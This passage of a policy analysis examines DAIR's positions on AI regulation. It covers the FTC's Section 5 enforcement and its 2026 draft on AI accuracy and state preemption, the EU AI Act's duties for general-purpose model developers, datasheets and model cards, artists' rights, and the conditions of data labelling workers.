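Section 5 is short and broad, so it can apply to products that nobody imagined when Congress wrote it. It also gives whoever runs the FTC a great deal of discretion.

In 2024, under Khan, the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later chairman, dissented, arguing that the FTC should not penalise the maker of a general tool just because other people might use it to deceive, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the FTC was to review its earlier investigations and orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Holland & Knight (2026). The FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025, as Skadden reported.

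Ferguson had a reasonable legal point, since the FTC must show substantial injury and a tool's capacity for misuse is weak evidence of it. Still, the order was lifted without any change in the statute.

In April 2026 Ferguson told a Senate committee that the FTC should not become the "general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*). He sounded tougher after the summer's hacking incidents. At a Reuters event on 25 September he said consumer protection law already covered AI agents, and he accused companies of describing agents in human terms to escape blame for what their products did. Hanna had objected to David Krueger's talk of autonomous AI on similar grounds a few months earlier. Zweifel-Keegan adds that Ferguson warned against listening only to established companies about how to regulate them. That warning is consistent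 with Gebru's views.

The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, reportedly covering the control of AI agents, the handling of consumer data and the summer's incidents. Zweifel-Keegan also expects the FTC to be able to enforce the safety commitments that AI companies made at the White House in September. A company that promises safeguards in public and then skips them may have deceived its customers. The commitments would then be more than the self-policing Gebru complained about, if the commissioners were willing to bring a case.

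### The 2026 proposal and state AI laws

A proposal from the same summer shows how the FTC could use Section 5 against rules meant to prevent discrimination. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The two sitting commissioners, both Republicans, approved a draft policy statement, which the FTC (2026) announced on 1 July. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have been published by early December.

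The draft applies the same law as the Workado case to a much less definite promise. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC says AI companies have told users, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give faithful and accurate answers. A company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving its users. Ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception, though misleading people about how often they occur may. The policy would mostly not cover Gebru's complaint about "faulty, unreliable systems", and it could treat some attempts to correct bias as deceptive.

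A program might rank women below equally qualified men because past managers did. Its developer might then adjust the rankings to comply with a state discrimination law without telling the employers who buy the program. Under the draft, the FTC could treat the adjustment as a deceptive distortion, and obeying state law would be no defence. A prominent enough disclosure might solve the problem, but Arnold & Porter note that it is unclear what a company would have to say, or how often.

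The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which may make developers liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a product. The FTC says such a law is "impliedly preempted", or overridden by federal law, to the extent that the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC rejects this argument in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). It says that obeying a state AI law is not deceptive and that only Congress can override such laws, which Congress tried and failed to do in 2025. Jung (2026), of the technology policy group TechFreedom, had already questioned the FTC's power in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*.

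EPIC is probably right that a policy statement cannot cancel a state law. A court would have to find a real conflict, which would be hard if a company could satisfy both sides by disclosing what it did. The more immediate risk is that companies will do less to comply with state law while they wait for a ruling.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. Free-market advocates also criticised it. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, share the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state rules, but they argue that officials would end up judging the politics of chatbots and that later administrations would use the power to promote their own views. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the FTC, because an agency that can punish hidden bias also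 decides what counts as bias.

It is unclear whether DAIR has taken a position on federal preemption, but much of the case for enforcing existing laws depends on the issue. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, so when the FTC loses interest, they have to rely on other federal laws, state officials and state law. Purnell and Thierer would let states keep enforcing their general laws against fraud and consumer harm, so a company in Workado's position could still face a state attorney general, but Colorado's duties on AI developers would be much less likely to survive.

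## What developers should owe: disclosure, data and working conditions

The European Union already imposes duties on AI developers, and DAIR tried to shape them while legislators were still negotiating. In April 2023 Gebru and Hanna helped to lead a policy brief on the EU's AI Act with colleagues from the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 other people and organisations joined them. The brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023), asked the EU not to exempt the original developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning models that people can adapt to many uses. DAIR signed as an institution, so the brief states its position as well as Gebru's and Hanna's.

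Sarah Myers West, one of the co-authors, said the discussions behind the five recommendations started before OpenAI launched ChatGPT (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*). That may be why the first recommendation is for a broad definition of general purpose AI. The group wanted the law to cover face recognition, translation and the statistical models a hospital might use to predict health risks, as well as chatbots. Hanna said a definition limited to relatively new technologies "would restrict the power of the AI Act".

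The group's second recommendation was to recognise that some risks are built into the model. A model can pick up hatred of a religious minority from its training text, or memorise someone's phone number, and carry either into every product that uses it. The group therefore wanted regulation to cover the whole product cycle, from collecting and labelling data to testing the model and putting it to use. It also opposed letting developers use a legal disclaimer to escape responsibility, and warned against a narrow set of tests that companies could treat as a checklist.

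### An unfair résumé screener

Résumé screening is one of the high-risk uses the group mentions. Suppose a large company trains a language model on text from the web, and a small software firm adapts it to rank job applicants. The tool ranks people with Turkish names below equally qualified people with German names. The firm didn't ask for this, and the model learned the association from training text that the firm has never seen.

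Under the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, the software firm alone would have been responsible for this, because it adapted the model for hiring. The draft attached duties to high-risk uses, and a model with no predetermined use did not count as high-risk.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, took a different position in 2022. Its version gave original developers some duties and left the details to the Commission. But a developer could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it had no "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. That exclusion might have left the software firm solely responsible again. The exception should not have applied if the developer knew that customers were screening résumés, but someone would have had to prove that.

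Under the brief, the developer would be accountable for its data and design choices, and the software firm for adapting the model to hiring. The developer would also have to carry out checks before release, even if it did not know that anyone planned to use the model on job applicants.

This division is sensible because each company answers for what it controls. But Gebru, Hanna and colleagues go too far when they write that such harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself". The software firm could test its tool with identical résumés under different names and correct any gap in the rankings, or decide not to sell the tool. It can't inspect the training data or repair the model for everyone else. If 200 firms build on the same model, one repair by the developer could replace 200 separate ones.

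### What disclosure would tell a regulator

DAIR's reply to the pause letter, a few weeks earlier, had called for transparency without going into detail. The brief is more specific and recommends building on datasheets and model cards. Gebru and her colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). She also co-authored *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), the paper led by Margaret Mitchell that proposed model cards.

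A datasheet accompanies a dataset, like the specification sheet for an electronic component. The people who made the dataset explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses they advise against. They are also asked who collected the data and how much those people earned. A model card lists the finished model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, and the test results for different groups of people, including groups defined by more than one trait, such as older women.

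For the résumé screener, a datasheet could show a regulator that the training text came mostly from sources with few Turkish names, or from forums full of insults. A model card could show whether the developer had tested for differences by ethnicity and whether it had advised against using the model in hiring. Neither document would prove that the tool treated a particular applicant unfairly, but they would help a lawyer work out what evidence to request next.

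Separate results for each demographic group matter because an average can hide a serious failure. If a face recognition system correctly identifies 99% of 900 white people and 70% of 100 black people, its overall accuracy is still 96.1%. DAIR cites this kind of gap as a reason not to write particular benchmarks into law.

Documentation has limits, because developers can leave things out and nobody can describe trillions of words of training text in much detail. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues treat documentation as only one step in a wider evaluation.

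### What the EU adopted

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later. But the Commission could investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Developers must now document their models for the authorities and for firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Firms that build on a model can also report its developer through a dedicated channel.

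DAIR and its allies got much of what they wanted on the principle that original developers should have their own duties. Many other groups lobbied for the same thing, so it is hard to say how much the brief contributed.

This definition is narrower than the one they proposed. The Commission's guidelines define GPAI models as those trained with more than 10^23 computing operations and able to generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would take about three years to reach that total. A hospital's risk model would normally fall outside the definition, though the Act may still regulate it as a high-risk use.

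Part of the disclaimer also survives in the Act as adopted. Under Article 25, a firm that turns another company's general AI system into a high-risk one takes over the main legal duties. The original company must normally help by providing information, unless it clearly ruled out that change. This exception is much narrower than the Council's because the separate duties on the underlying model still apply.

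Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights. Threats to fundamental rights are the closest to the brief's concerns, and assessing them nearly became optional. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, a group of organisations that did not include DAIR protested in 2025 that a draft code of practice had made this assessment voluntary. They said the change would shift the work to downstream companies, which Gebru and Hanna had warned about two years earlier.

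The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules. Many had published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which gives even companies that would rather not disclose information a reason to answer.

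In November, a group of campaigners and researchers complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists résumé-sorting software as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the rules for such uses until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Until then, job applicants whom the software treats unfairly have to rely mainly on older laws, such as those against discrimination.

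### Artists

Hanna and Gebru applied the demand for disclosure to image generators in *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023), which they wrote with Harry Jiang and others, including artists. They describe the harms to artists as lost income, damaged reputations, plagiarism and copyright infringement. Their recommendations include a law requiring organisations to disclose their training data, and tools that help artists keep their work out of training sets unless they consent.

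EU copyright law generally allows developers to mine work that is lawfully available online without first asking for consent, unless the rights holder has objected. The AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy that respects those objections, but an illustrator who has never heard of a dataset is unlikely to object to it. The 2023 brief similarly calls opt-in and opt-out schemes insufficient when companies keep their data and design choices secret.

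Disclosure would also help artists get paid, since they can't bill a company for a picture without knowing that the company used it, but it would not settle the price. If a developer set aside $50 million for two billion images, artists would get 2.5 cents per image, or $10 for 400 pictures. For most artists, the right to refuse is probably worth more than a share of such a fund, unless they can bargain together.

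### Data workers

Collective bargaining is central to DAIR's work on labour. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Williams, Miceli and Gebru describe an industry that recruits refugees, prisoners and other people with few options, often through contractors, and pays some of them as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. In Kenya, content moderators working for Meta through the contractor Sama had 50 seconds to judge a violent video, however long it was. Williams writes from experience as an Amazon driver. Fastening their seat belts up to 300 times a day would have put her and many of her colleagues behind schedule, so they buckled the belts behind their backs. The monitoring system checked only that the belt was buckled.

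The three argue that ending exploitation would also slow the spread of harmful AI by making it less profitable. That seems doubtful for the richest companies. Raising the pay of 5,000 full-time workers by $8 an hour would cost about $80 million a year, which a company with $20 billion in revenue could absorb without changing its plans. But such a company also can't plausibly say that it can't afford the raise.

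For the Data Workers' Inquiry, DAIR and two German institutions paid data workers to investigate their own workplaces. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues report in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (2025) that 25 workers took part between 2023 and 2025. The workers came from Syria, Lebanon, Venezuela, Colombia, Brazil, Germany, France, Spain, Nigeria and Kenya. Each earned €35 an hour, the rate for a junior researcher in Germany, for 50 to 70 hours of work. They interviewed colleagues and produced 21 pieces, including comics, podcasts and documentaries, about unpaid wages, insecurity, the treatment of migrants and women, and the psychological toll of the work.

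Mophat Okinyi labelled text in Nairobi, some of it describing child rape, for what became ChatGPT. He had nightmares and woke up screaming, and his wife left him. He said the workers got one session with a counsellor, who did not understand the job. Rand and Hendrix (2024) published his account in *Data Workers, In Their Own Voices*. Okinyi also checked the quality of other people's work and noticed that frustrated workers labelled data inaccurately, which gives even an indifferent customer a reason to care about their conditions. Krystal Kauffman described a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk marking footpaths across a border on satellite images. Kauffman stopped, not knowing whether the client meant to help the people crossing or to detain them.

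These accounts are good evidence of how the work can harm people, but not of how often it does. The organisers chose only workers who were already involved in organising, so people with grievances are probably overrepresented. However, not all the participants shared the politics of the project, whose method comes from a questionnaire Karl Marx wrote in 1880. One favoured free-market policies.

The researchers' requests to lawmakers are less developed than their descriptions of the problem. Williams, Miceli and Gebru end with a call for stronger labour protections and "real consequences" for companies that break them, but most of their advice is for researchers and journalists. Kauffman is more concrete. She wants companies to tell workers what a task is for, warn them about disturbing material and provide proper mental-health support. In the joint statement *Turkopticon and The Distributed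 AI Research (DAIR) Institute Applaud Congressional Letter*, Kauffman and Hanna (2023) welcomed a letter in which members of Congress questioned nine technology companies about data work. Kauffman complained in the statement of mass rejections, in which a client turns down all the submitted work, keeps the data and pays nothing. Requiring clients to pay for any work they keep would address that abuse directly.

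Some of the workers took their demands to the European Parliament. Miceli read a letter from Meta moderators in Germany at what Miceli and colleagues call a parliamentary hearing. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data worker living in Colombia, testified for a network of Latin American workers. Both appearances may have been part of an informal event that Miceli co-hosted in November 2024. Kauffman has also spoken at the Parliament about organising digital workers, according to the Weizenbaum Institute.

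The Commission's list of GPAI duties does not include fair pay or counselling for data workers. The EU cannot easily set wages in Nairobi, but it could make developers disclose which contractors labelled their data and what the workers earned. Gebru's datasheet already includes a question about this, and the brief includes labelling in the product cycle that regulators should oversee.

### Checking without a settled test

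Gebru, Hanna and colleagues want GPAI systems to go through "rigorous diligence, validation, and scrutiny" before release. They also say there is no stable standard for evaluating such systems. Without one, an inspector would have no threshold for deciding whether a system passes.

Mehtab Khan, another co-author, told Hendrix that a regulator worried about copyright could still look at how a company collects its data, from which sources and under what licensing terms. Answering these factual questions does not require a theory of how to measure intelligence or fairness.

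The inspector could also ask for tests of particular harms. For hiring, the developer might run 1,000 pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name, one German and one Turkish. If the model recommends 300 applicants with German names and 240 with Turkish ones, the inspector could raise the gap with the developer. The brief doesn't say who decides how large a gap is too large. The software firm would also adapt the model after the test, and its changes could widen the gap or close it.

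So the proposal works better as a duty to investigate and disclose than as an exam. A company could still produce thorough paperwork for a bad model, which is the superficial exercise the group warned about. Inspectors would need access to the model itself to guard against that. In July 2026, the Commission adopted rules for its own evaluations of GPAI models, including access through the interfaces that software developers use, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

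### Scrutiny and licensing

Under the licensing that Altman proposed, a model cannot be released until the regulator acts, whereas the brief requires the developer to do checks before release but does not appear to require anyone's permission to go ahead.

The difference shrinks if the regulator can intervene early. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission may evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. A company that expects an objection may well wait for informal approval, even though the law does not require it.

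DAIR does not say what should happen to a model that does badly under scrutiny. If the developer may release it anyway, the scrutiny amounts to disclosure, with the threat of lawsuits later. A regulator that could stop the release would have much of a licensing agency's power. DAIR's stated aim of blocking AI that does more harm than good seems to require a regulator that can stop releases.

Some of the objections to licensing also apply to DAIR's proposal. Large companies can more easily pay for documentation and testing, and the brief's broad definition would cover small developers that Altman's capability threshold would have exempted. The group points out that many GPAI developers are large companies, and it wants lawmakers to consult researchers and civil society on the standards. This consultation could reduce the industry's influence over the rules, but it would not make them cheaper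 to follow.

DAIR's positions are consistent if it objects to who designs the rules and how they justify them, rather than to officials delaying a product at all. Neither Gebru nor Hanna seems to have said that officials should never do so. Some signatories of the brief feared extinction, including Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction a few weeks later, and David Krueger, whom Hanna accused in 2026 of "displacing accountability".
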